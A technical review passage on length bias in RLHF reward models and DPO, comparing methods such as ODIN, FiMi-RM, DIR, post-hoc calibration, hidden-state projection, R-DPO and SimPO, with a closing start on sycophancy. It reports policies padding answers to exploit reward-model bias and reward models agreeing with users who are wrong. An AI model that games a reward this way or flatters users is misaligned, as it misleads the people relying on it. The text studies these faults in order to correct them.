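Chen and colleagues set both λ_L and λ_O to 1 and discarded the length head before tuning the policy. During training, the length head can capture the part of the labels that length explains, so the quality head doesn't need to capture it.

A reward can have zero linear correlation with length and still depend on it. If a third of answers have 100 tokens and score 0, a third have 200 tokens and score 1, and a third have 300 tokens and score 0, the correlation is zero. But with β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a 200-token answer over a 100-token one by e^10, or about 22,000, so a policy that usually wrote 100 tokens would double the length of its answers.

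ODIN's penalty also has the weakness of a pooled correlation. A batch contains answers to many prompts, and the length loss handles winning and losing answers separately. The network can therefore reduce the correlation by shifting all its scores on a prompt by the same amount, which doesn't affect tuning.

The results are consistent with this weakness. On test data from OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations, the correlation between reward and length was −0.03 for ODIN. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.01, compared with 0.42 for a standard reward model. Yet ODIN was much more accurate when the preferred answer was the longer one than when it was the shorter one.

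| Reward model | Accuracy when longer answer won | Accuracy when shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

People preferred the longer answer in 66% of these pairs. The standard reward model therefore chose the longer answer in about 0.66 × 86.8% + 0.34 × 60.7%, or 78%, of pairs. The same calculation gives 73% for ODIN. ODIN therefore kept most of the preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt, even though it removed the overall correlation with length. Some of that preference may be justified, but ODIN still chose the longer answer more often than people did.

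Chen and colleagues compared policies whose responses had similar average lengths. At 210 tokens or more, policies tuned with ODIN scored higher than those tuned with a standard reward model, even when the standard model was combined with an explicit length penalty.

### Fitting a curve before removing it

FiMi-RM, the method that Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, propose, replaces the straight line with a learned curve. Training has three stages:

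1. A standard reward model trains on preference pairs and acquires whatever length bias they teach.
2. A small network f, which sees only the number of tokens in an answer, learns to predict the reward. Its training maximises |ρ(r, f(L))|.
3. The reward model trains on the Bradley-Terry loss plus |ρ(r, f(L))|, so it now tries to make its scores uncorrelated with the curve. Every eight steps, training switches between the reward model and f, so that the curve keeps up with the changing scores.

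In the example with scores of 0, 1 and 0, the small network can learn exactly that curve. The correlation is then 1, so the penalty is positive, whereas ODIN's would be zero. If no curve correlates with the reward, the average reward must be the same at every length, because otherwise the curve of those averages would correlate with it.

On a dataset derived from HH, the fitted curve rose steeply and almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases declined slightly. A fixed deduction per token would therefore overcorrect longer answers, as in the earlier example of a reward that levels off at 300 tokens.

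Zhao and colleagues tested reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. People had preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The last column below is calculated from that figure and the two accuracies, and is approximate because the two answers in a few pairs are equally long.

| Reward model | Accuracy when longer answer won | Accuracy when shorter answer won | Chooses longer answer |
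|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Qwen, ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Qwen, FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |
| Gemma, standard | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Gemma, ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
| Gemma, FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

FiMi-RM reduced the reward model's preference for longer answers to roughly the labellers' level, or slightly below. Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 70.1% to 69.8% for Qwen and rising from 66.4% to 67.3% for Gemma. FiMi-RM also pools answers across prompts, so pooling can't fully explain why ODIN left so much of the preference in place.

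The policies' answers were also shorter than with the standard reward model. When the reward model chose the best of eight answers, mean length fell from 148 to 125 tokens for Qwen and from 179 to 123 for Gemma. When it relabelled 8,000 pairs for DPO, the tuned policies' mean length fell from 254 to 174 tokens for Qwen and from 267 to 189 for Gemma. Length-controlled win rates against the untuned model rose by 2 to 4 percentage points in all four cases. Each win rate has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the consistency of the gains is more convincing than any single one.

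Zhao and colleagues doubt that the correlation between reward and length should be zero. Thorough answers tend to be longer, and users sometimes ask for detail. FiMi-RM removes the average effect of length regardless of its cause.

### From invariance to equal distributions

A reward model can favour long answers even if long and short answers get the same average score. Suppose every short answer scores 1, while half of the long answers score 0 and half score 2. The average is 1 at both lengths, so FiMi-RM's penalty is zero. But if half of a policy's answers are long, best-of-4 sampling selects a long answer 69% of the time. This is a fault if long answers' scores vary more because the reward model is less reliable on them, but not if the variation reflects real differences in quality.

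Wang, Zhao and colleagues, whose method of sorting answers into length bins appeared earlier, start from a stricter definition of what it means to ignore length. Let T be a prompt and its answer, and T(z) the version that would have existed if the answer had length z. A reward is counterfactually invariant to length if

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all lengths z and z′.

Testing this directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in length and the things that length affects. Such pairs are very hard to obtain because a 50-token version of a 100-token answer usually leaves something out.

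Wang and colleagues therefore derive a condition they can check on ordinary data. They use a causal diagram to divide the prompt and answer into parts that length influences and a part that it doesn't. An invariant reward can depend only on the part that length doesn't influence, which is statistically independent of length in the diagram, so the reward must be independent of length too. The distribution of rewards should then be the same for short answers as for long ones.

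The reverse does not hold. A reward can be independent of length overall and still change whenever an answer gets longer, as in this invented case:

| Type of question | Score of short answer | Score of long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 0 | 1 |
| Request for a travel plan | 1 | 0 |

A reward model might give a score of 1 to long answers to factual questions and to short travel plans, and 0 to everything else. If both types of question are equally common, half of the short answers score 1 and so do half of the long ones. The reward is therefore independent of length overall, but a policy tuned on it would pad its answers to factual questions and make its travel plans too short.

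The independence condition is necessary only if the diagram is correct. Hard questions may call for long answers, and people who take more care may write more. The part of an answer that length does not influence could then still be related to length. If so, an accurate reward for that part would violate the condition, and enforcing independence would overcorrect.

To enforce the condition, Wang and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. It relies on a kernel k(a, b), a function that is large when two rewards are similar. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2), which gives 1 for equal rewards, 0.607 for rewards one point apart and 0.135 for rewards two points apart. For a short and a long bin,

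MMD² = mean k within the short bin + mean k within the long bin − 2 · mean k between the bins.

Take a short bin with rewards 0 and 1 and a long bin with rewards 1 and 2. Within the short bin there are four pairings, counting each reward with itself, and their kernel values are 1, 0.607, 0.607 and 1, with a mean of 0.803. The long bin gives the same mean. Between the bins, the values are 0.607, 0.135, 1 and 0.607, with a mean of 0.587. The penalty is

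0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587 = 0.432.

Lowering both long rewards by one point makes the bins identical and brings the penalty to zero. In the earlier example with equal averages, the short bin has rewards 1 and 1, and the long bin has rewards 0 and 2. The penalty is then 1 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.607, or about 0.35, so it detects a difference in spread that comparing averages would miss.

The full loss adds this penalty for every pair of bins:

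loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · Σ MMD(bin m, bin m′).

Ten bins require 45 comparisons and thirty bins require 435. More bins detect finer differences, but each contains fewer answers. With thirty bins, a batch of 128 pairs (256 answers) leaves only eight or nine answers per bin, so the estimates become noisy. The bins also mix answers to different prompts, as ODIN's batches do.

A conditional variant of the penalty compares winners only with winners and losers only with losers. For example, a reward model might give every winner 1 and every loser 0, in data where long answers win 70% of the time and short answers 30%. Length makes no difference to the score within either group, so the conditional penalty is zero and the model can keep the relationship between length and winning. The unconditional penalty would be 0.13, because more of the long answers are winners.

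The relationship between length and preference in the labels may itself be biased. If long answers won 70% of the time only because labellers liked length, a reward model that reproduced the labels perfectly would incur no conditional penalty. The unconditional penalty is safer in that case, but the conditional one is safer when longer answers really are better.

For the length experiment, Wang and colleagues used a Llama-3 8B model and the Alpaca preference data. They tuned policies with 60 combinations of bin count, penalty weight and KL coefficient. For comparison, they used a standard reward model with 56 combinations of KL coefficient, learning rate and direct length penalty. In plots of win rate against answer length, both variants did better overall than the standard reward model with its length penalty. The paper gives no summary figure for the gain, so the plots support the direction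 of the effect better than its size.

In another test, reward models ranked 50 answers to each prompt. As the penalty weight increased, shorter answers moved up the ranking. This confirms that the penalty affects choices between answers to the same prompt, even though its bins are pooled across prompts. But shorter answers would also move up if the correction went too far, so the ranking alone isn't enough to choose the best weight.

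### Hiding which answer is longer

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, avoid the problem of mixed prompts by looking only at pairs. Their method, DIR, labels each pair with b = 1 if the preferred answer is longer and b = 0 otherwise. Its objective is to maximise

I(prediction; prompt and answers) − λ · I(prediction; b),

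where the prediction is the reward model's choice of winner. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it detects curves and other patterns that a correlation misses.

The choices in the ODIN experiment illustrate the scale of the mutual information between a reward model's choice and which answer is longer. If two answers appear in random order and the model chooses the longer one 78% of the time, the mutual information is 0.17 nats. It is 0.11 nats at 73% and zero at 50%.

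Li and colleagues can't compute either term exactly for a large network, so they use bounds. A standard lower bound on the first term equals the negative of the Bradley-Terry loss plus a constant, so ordinary reward training already maximises this bound.

The second term takes two steps. The network computes its prediction from the hidden states of the two answers, so the prediction can't carry more information about length than those states do. A small classifier q then tries to guess b from the difference between the hidden states. The estimate of the information they contain is

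mean of log q(b | hidden states) − mean of log q(b′ | hidden states),

where b is the pair's own label and b′ is a label from a randomly chosen pair.

Suppose the preferred answer is longer in half of the pairs and the classifier always gives 90% to the correct label. The first mean is log 0.9, or −0.105. A random label is right half the time, so the second mean is (log 0.9 + log 0.1) / 2, or −1.204. The estimate is the difference, 1.10 nats. A yes-or-no label can't carry more than 0.69 nats, so the bound is loose. But it falls to zero when the classifier can do no better than 50%, and DIR pushes the reward model towards that point.

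Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier fails. The estimate is an upper bound only if the classifier is good enough, and a weak classifier would make the hidden states appear to contain less information about length than they do. The debiasing loss printed in the paper has the opposite sign to the one its argument requires, so anyone who implements the method from the formula needs to reverse the sign.

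DIR is stricter than the other penalties in that it is designed to remove information about which answer is longer from the hidden states, including information that the final layer would never have used. It is less strict about the size of the difference, because the label is the same whether the answers differ by 5 tokens or 500.

The experiments used a Llama 3.1 8B reward model and about 80,000 public preference pairs. The preferred responses were shorter on average, at 623 tokens against 707 for the rejected ones, counting the prompt, but the standard reward model still had a correlation of 0.53 between reward and length on RM-Bench. DIR reduced this only to 0.47, the lowest of the methods tested. This correlation is pooled across prompts, so some of what remains may reflect harmless differences between them.

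RM-Bench's splits are more informative because they compare answers to the same prompt.

| DIR penalty weight λ | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 73.6% | 47.9% |
| 10 | 74.9% | 71.3% | 64.4% |

With λ = 1, the reward model is still 41 points more accurate on the easy split, where style favours the correct answer, than on the hard one. With λ = 10, the gap is 10 points, but Li and colleagues recommend λ = 1 because the higher weight caused a large drop in accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The drop on RM-Bench's normal split was only about 2 points, so how much correction seems excessive depends on the benchmark.

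With λ = 1, a Llama 3.1 8B policy tuned with PPO averaged 679 tokens on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests, compared with 754 for the baseline. It won 54.3% of comparisons with the baseline. On AlpacaEval, its length-controlled win rate was 19.7%, compared with 13.2% for a policy tuned on a public Skywork reward model. Without the length adjustment, the rates were much closer, at 31.3% and 29.4%.

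The same penalty can be added to the DPO loss, where it reduced the mean length only from 701 to 685 tokens and raised the win rate against the starting model from 44% to 49%. The tuned model was still no better than the starting model, so in this setting the penalty mainly limited the damage from DPO.

### Changing the pairs instead of the loss

The alternative to these penalties is to add or remove preference pairs until length no longer predicts the winner. Singhal and colleagues tried the simplest version, which keeps equal numbers of pairs with longer and shorter winners at each length difference. On the Stack data, the tuned policy then wrote shorter answers than before tuning and won more comparisons. On RLCD, balancing left a strong correlation with length. They also created pairs in which a prompt's losing answer was marked as better than a good answer to a different prompt. In preliminary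 tests, this made reward models more robust and less dependent on length, although the pairs did not target length.

Counterfactual data augmentation goes further by adding newly written answers. In principle, it could supply pairs of answers with the same content at two lengths, which Wang and colleagues considered too hard to obtain. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a less direct method, Crome, which doesn't require the developer to list the spurious features.

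A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or damage one quality at a time. For example, if an answer gives the boiling point of water as 100 °C, the damaged version might change this to 90 °C and keep the rest. The original is labelled as better, and training on the pair teaches the reward model to respond to accuracy when little else differs.

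Crome also adds pairs that should tie. It takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question, so that neither is any use. For these pairs, the loss is

tie loss = −½ [log σ(gap) + log σ(−gap)],

which is smallest, at 0.69, when both answers have the same score.

Suppose the two answers explain volcanoes in 100 and 500 tokens, and Crome pairs them with a question about tax returns. A reward model that adds 0.002 points per token scores the longer answer 0.8 points higher. This raises the tie loss to 0.77, and training pushes the two scores closer together. The developer doesn't have to specify length, and the same pair also discourages a preference for headings or a confident tone.

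A reward model could still learn to reward length only when an answer is relevant. It would score both volcano answers equally low on the tax question but keep rewarding padding on questions about volcanoes. The rewritten pairs are meant to help with relevant answers, but language models often lengthen an explanation when they improve it, so these pairs can reintroduce a length bias. Crome reuses its rewritten pairs as ties on unrelated questions partly to counter this.

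Srivastava and colleagues also tested a more direct tie, in which a language model rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the loser's style. This is closer to a true counterfactual, but the rewritten content never matches exactly, so the tie label trains the reward model to ignore a real difference. Ties that used unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, while the matched rewrites worked best on reWordBench, which changes the wording or adds irrelevant text while preserving the meaning.

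The theoretical analysis gives some reason to expect the approach to scale. Under idealised assumptions, including perfect rewrites, the error in the learned reward grows only slowly with the number of spurious features. A developer might therefore deal with many unknown biases without collecting examples of each. Real rewrites change several things at once, so the result is stronger evidence for the idea than for how well it works in practice.

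Crome raised RewardBench accuracy from 79.1% to 85.5% for a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. RRM, an earlier augmentation method, reached 83.5%. Safety and reasoning questions account for most of Crome's advantage. On the benchmark's harder chat questions, Crome scored 65.8%, above the standard model's 58.9% but below RRM's 69.2%. These scores, and the results on reWordBench, are only indirect evidence about length.

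## Can length bias be removed after the reward model is trained?

Developers often download a reward model that someone else trained, so they can't add a penalty to its training loss. They can still adjust its scores, edit the hidden state it computes them from, or add a length term to the loss that trains the policy. These corrections need no new human labels, but each depends on an assumption about how length relates to quality. If that assumption is wrong, the correction can turn a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones.

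### What a fixed penalty costs

The simplest correction subtracts the same amount for every token:

r'(x, y) = r(x, y) − α · |y|,

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The coefficient α sets an exchange rate between quality and brevity. With α = 0.002, an answer with 100 extra tokens needs 0.2 more points from the reward model to tie with the shorter one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that lead corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. With α = 0.01, the longer answer needs a full point, or a 73% chance. The penalty would then discourage a 100-token explanation that two-thirds of labellers wanted.

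Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, give the optimal policy under this penalty:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − α|y|) / β) / Z(x).

The KL coefficient β doesn't affect the break-even point, but a smaller β makes the policy respond more strongly on either side of it. With β = 0.1, if an answer's extra quality is 0.1 points less than the penalty for its extra length, its odds fall by a factor of 2.7.

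The same α can impose a large penalty for one reward model and a negligible one for another, because their scores have different scales. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character, which takes 0.6 points off an answer with 600 extra characters. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues measured an average gap between good and bad answers of 2.8 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 10.7 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. A 0.6-point penalty is about a fifth of the gap for AllenAI-Llama-8B and about a twentieth of the gap for Skywork-Qwen-8B.

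When Huang and colleagues used reward models to rank language models, the length penalty made one reward model's ranking worse and had no effect on another's. The right penalty coefficient also depends on how much the answers differ in length. About 40% of answer pairs on RewardBench differed by more than 600 characters, compared with over 60% on AlpacaEval, so a penalty that suits RewardBench can be too strong for AlpacaEval.

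### Fitting a curve to the scores

Huang and colleagues avoid choosing a coefficient by estimating the length bias from the reward model's own scores. They assume that each score is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Score a collection of answers and record the length and reward of each.
2. For a given length, take the answers closest to it in length. Give each one the weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance from the given length and D is the distance of the farthest answer included. An answer halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.67.
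3. Fit a straight line to the weighted points and read off the predicted reward at that length.
4. Reduce the weight of answers whose rewards are far from the prediction, and fit again. This stops a few extreme scores from distorting the curve.
5. Subtract the predicted reward from the actual reward.

Repeating this at every length produces a smooth curve, a technique called locally weighted regression. Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

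Suppose the curve predicts a reward of 1.0 at 400 characters, 1.8 at 1,200 and 1.9 at 2,000. Subtracting these predictions leaves 0.4 points for a 2,000-character answer that scored 2.3 and 0.5 for a 400-character answer that scored 1.5, so the shorter answer now ranks higher. The correction subtracts only 0.1 points more at 2,000 characters than at 1,200, because the predicted reward hardly rises there. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character would subtract 0.8 more. Doubling every score also doubles the curve, so the correction stays in proportion to the scores.

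The correction is right only if true quality doesn't depend on length. Formally, Huang and colleagues assume that for answers A and B of any two lengths,

average of r_true(A) − r_true(B), given both lengths, = 0.

If detailed answers really are 0.3 points better on average, the curve includes those 0.3 points and the correction removes them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, for example when every prompt asks for a concise answer. They therefore let the developer multiply the curve by a constant before subtracting it, but choosing the constant requires some knowledge of how length relates to quality. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that existing length corrections often overcorrect and make the tuned policy worse.

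The curve also pools answers to different prompts, so subtracting it can create a preference for short answers, as in the earlier pooled-slope example. Fein and colleagues later found such reversals in a best-of-64 test.

### How well calibration worked

Huang and colleagues tested 33 public reward models on RewardBench. Local regression alone raised the average score by 2.93 points, and the paper's headline gain of 3.11 points comes from applying it on top of the fixed penalty. Regression alone lowered the scores of five models, by at most about one point. The average absolute rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.21 with the fixed penalty and to 0.02 with regression.

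These gains may overstate the improvement, because some of them could come from matching RewardBench's own bias towards short answers. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 60% overall and about 90% on the harder chat questions. The best average score came from subtracting 1.4 times the fitted curve, which goes beyond removing the correlation with length and makes the reward models favour shorter answers.

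The same procedure works for other features that a program can count. Calibrating for headings, lists and bold text raised the average score by 1.86 points. Calibrating for formatting and length together raised it by 2.58 points, less than calibrating for length alone did. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because the two features are correlated, which their method doesn't take into account.

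The policy experiments are more informative because they don't rely on RewardBench. The reward models scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO. The table gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates that Huang and colleagues reported.

| Policy and reward model | Original reward | Fixed penalty | Local regression |
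|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 41.0% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 63.2% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

Regression beat the original reward by 8.3 points on average, and the fixed penalty achieved about 70% of that gain. A simple penalty is therefore a strong baseline when its coefficient happens to suit the reward model. The Llama policies' average answer length grew from 1,967 characters to more than 2,400 with the original rewards, but was about 1,860 with calibrated rewards. Length-controlled win rates can overrate short answers, but that error is likely to be smaller here because the calibrated policies' answers stayed close to their original length.

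### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's hidden state instead of its score. They look for a direction in the hidden state that represents verbosity and remove it before the final layer computes the reward.

To find the direction, they use the concise and verbose correct answers from the maths test described earlier. They record the hidden state at the last token of each answer, average the hidden states for each type, and take the difference:

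p = (mean h_verbose − mean h_concise) / ‖mean h_verbose − mean h_concise‖.

The division gives p a length of one. Both averages come from correct answers to the same problems, so p should mostly reflect verbosity. The correction then subtracts the part of any new hidden state h that lies along p:

h' = h − α (p · h) p.

Here α is the strength of the correction, and α = 1 removes that part completely. To correct several biases at once, Fein and colleagues find a direction for each, make the directions perpendicular to one another, and remove them all.

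This example uses a hidden state of two numbers, although a real one has thousands. If h = (2, 1) and p = (0.6, 0.8), then p · h is 2, so full correction gives h' = (0.8, −0.6). If the final layer multiplies the two numbers by 1 and 0.5 respectively and adds the results, the correction lowers the reward from 2.5 to 0.5.

For a linear final layer with weights w, the corrected reward is

r' = r − α (p · h)(w · p).

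The term w · p measures how much the final layer rewards verbosity. It is positive if the reward model favours verbose answers and negative if it penalises them, so the same formula corrects either bias without the developer needing to know its direction in advance. Unlike calibration, the method requires access to the reward model's hidden states.

### Newer reward models that penalise long answers

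The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one in the maths test, before and after projection.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
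| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa is no more accurate than chance when the correct answer is concise, so its 83.7% accuracy when the correct answer is verbose comes from a preference for longer answers. Projection removes that preference, leaving accuracy at chance in both cases.

The four newer models have the opposite bias. Before projection, making a correct answer verbose lowered their accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points. Fein and colleagues suggest that the cause is training data curated to remove the old preference for long answers, though they didn't test this. Projection reduced these drops to between 3.0 and 6.4 points and barely changed accuracy on concise answers. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was small and not statistically significant.

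The difference between verbose and concise answers seems to lie mostly along one direction. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, a linear classifier could separate the two almost perfectly before that direction was projected out, but did little better than guessing afterwards. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it could still separate them fairly well afterwards, so removing one direction left some information about length.

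Calibration and projection can push the same reward model in opposite directions. All four newer models have a positive pooled correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2, so calibration would make them penalise long answers more. Projection raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's pooled correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 and lowered DeBERTa's to 0.07. Fein and colleagues count both changes as successes, but by Huang and colleagues' standard, the AllenAI model became more biased.

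Projection had little effect on general accuracy. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3% across the five reward models. DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost the most, about two points each, while Skywork-Llama-8B gained 0.1. Fein and colleagues report that the corrected models are statistically no worse than the originals, but their test allows for a loss of up to five points. Five points is roughly the spread between the top five models on the leaderboard, so the small changes in the individual models' scores are more reassuring than the test.

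### Penalties for admitting uncertainty

Fein and colleagues applied the same method to a bias against hedged answers. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers in four sets of questions. A good reward model should score a direct correct answer above a hedged correct one, and both above any wrong answer. It should also score a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one.

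Before projection, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. After projection, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6, depending on the reward model.

After projection, Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for direct answers over hedged ones depended much more on whether it ranked the answers to a question correctly. This suggests that the correction did something more useful than make the reward model indifferent to hedging. Averaged over the four datasets, the model originally preferred the direct version of a correct answer 98% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 94% of the time on questions it got wrong. After projection, these figures were 65% and 39%.

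Full-strength projection isn't always best. In another test, answers ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers measured the correlation between the reward model's preferred confidence level and its accuracy. Full projection raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, while half strength left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35. The direction in the Llama model apparently contained useful information about confidence as well as a bias. This overlap is a bigger obstacle for sycophancy, where projection tends to reduce helpful agreement along with harmful agreement.

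### A length term in the DPO loss

In DPO, a length penalty has to go into the policy's loss. Park and colleagues derive one by starting from the fixed penalty. Solving their formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + α|y| + β log Z(x).

As in ordinary DPO, the last term cancels. The result, known as R-DPO, is

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)).

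The penalty has a plus sign because, when the winner is longer, the added term already accounts for part of its win, leaving the policy less to learn from the pair. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero. With α = 0.01, the gradient has a weight of σ(−1), or 0.27, if the winner is 100 tokens longer, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. Pairs with shorter winners then count 2.7 times as much. Shen and colleagues got a similar effect by using a small reward model to absorb the length bias. The term also avoids the problem of pooling because it compares answers to the same prompt.

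Park and colleagues tested R-DPO with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. In Anthropic's HH data, preferred answers averaged 80 tokens, only about four more than rejected ones. Yet policies tuned with ordinary DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. R-DPO kept lengths much closer to those of the untuned model. Its win rates were slightly higher than ordinary DPO's on HH and slightly lower on a summarisation dataset, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour long answers, so roughly matching DPO's win rates with much shorter answers is a good result.

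The experiments also show why a developer should test for bias on the policy's own answers. DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the HH data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers from the tuned policies, even when training had included the length term.

### Why summed log-ratios can favour length

Biased labels may be only part of the problem. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that the DPO loss has a length bias of its own. The implicit reward is a sum over the tokens in an answer:

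implicit reward = β · Σ log(π(token) / π_ref(token)).

Suppose training has made every token in both answers 2% more likely, which adds about 0.02 per token to the sum. With β = 0.1, a 300-token answer has an implicit reward of about 0.6 and a 100-token answer has about 0.2. The long answer's reward is 0.4 higher, although the policy hasn't learned to favour its tokens over the short answer's. This gap lowers the loss if the long answer is the winner and raises it if the short one is. The same small change per token therefore reduces the loss more when the winner is long.

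Other parts of the loss partly offset this. DPO gives less weight to pairs in which the preferred response already scores much higher than the other. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) note in *SimPO* that dividing by the reference policy's probability counteracts some of the length bias in plain log-probabilities. Experiments are needed to determine how much bias remains.

Lu and colleagues used DPO to train a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each of two subsets of the same preference data. The preferred answer was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 51.0% with longer preferred answers and 40.6% with shorter ones. Always rewarding the shorter answer could also teach a model to leave things out, so this gap alone doesn't prove that the loss is at fault.

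Their method, SamPO, uses the same number of tokens in both sums. If the winner has 300 tokens and the loser 100, it picks 100 of the winner's tokens at random and adds up only their log-ratios. In the example above, both answers then have an implicit reward of 0.2. With SamPO, accuracy was 50.8% on the long-winner data and 49.7% on the short-winner data. The labels were unchanged, so the loss seems to have caused most of the damage.

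*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also attributes part of the problem to the loss. It changes how the loss counts the likelihood of long answers, and reports better performance with outputs 10% to 40% shorter.

### Averaging the log-probabilities

Meng and colleagues drop the reference policy and use the average log-probability per token as the reward. The SimPO loss is

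loss = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ),

where γ is the margin by which the winner should lead.

Without a reference policy, dividing the log-probability by length is essential. If a model gives each token a probability of 50%, a 100-token answer has a total log-probability of −69 and a 200-token answer has −139. A preferred answer of 200 tokens would need an average token probability of about 71% to match a rejected answer of 100 tokens. Training on the totals would therefore inflate the probabilities of long answers. Dividing by length gives both answers an average of −0.69, so neither has an advantage.

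When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO, the policy wrote long, repetitive answers. Its length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% with one version of Mistral 7B and from 32.1% to 19.1% with another. But SimPO's answers were about as long as DPO's. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO averaged 1,825 characters and DPO 1,837, while SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 4.4 points higher.

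Lu and colleagues compared the methods using nearly the same training settings for each.

| Training | Tulu 2 13B, mean tokens | Tulu 2 13B, length-controlled win rate | Llama 3 8B, mean tokens | Llama 3 8B, length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 262 | 10.0% | 421 | 22.9% |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0% | 422 | 23.2% |
| R-DPO | 250 | 13.4% | 377 | 27.4% |
| SimPO | 336 | 7.8% | 375 | 31.3% |
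| SamPO | 339 | 17.6% | 375 | 32.0% |

Only R-DPO prevented the Tulu model's answers from growing. SamPO removed just 30% of the increase, as one would expect if the labels also favour length. SimPO and SamPO change how the loss adds up tokens, but training still makes a padded answer more likely if labellers preferred it. R-DPO can also offset the labellers' preference for length if the developer chooses a suitable α.

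SimPO's poor result with Tulu may be partly due to the shared settings. When Meng and colleagues tuned the settings for each method separately, SimPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than both DPO and R-DPO in all four comparisons.

SimPO also shortened answers far too much in one case. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia on the HH data, answers averaged 250 tokens with DPO, 113 with SamPO and 15 with SimPO. Where the preferred answer in the data offered to send some links, the SimPO model answered only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO model's answers to the untuned model's 79% of the time, compared with 74% for DPO, so the win rate did not reveal that the answers were too short.

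## What reduces sycophancy in the reward?

Sycophancy is harder to correct than length because it has no simple measure like a word count. A developer has to judge both whether a reply agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong. Even agreement can be hard to detect, since a reply can endorse a claim through its tone or by leaving out objections.

Agreeing with the user is also often correct, partly because a user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a reward model gives answer A a 60% chance of being correct and answer B a 40% chance, and users who suggest one of the two are right 70% of the time. When a user suggests B, the odds in favour of B become (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.3), or about 1.6 to 1, so B is now the better choice. A correction that removed all influence of the user's opinion would still favour A, the less likely answer.

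The test by Fein and colleagues described earlier avoids this ambiguity because it uses only questions that each reward model answers correctly unprompted. The five models still agreed with a wrong user 24% to 63% of the time and with a correct user 60% to 99.6% of the time.

### Why removing an agreement direction fails

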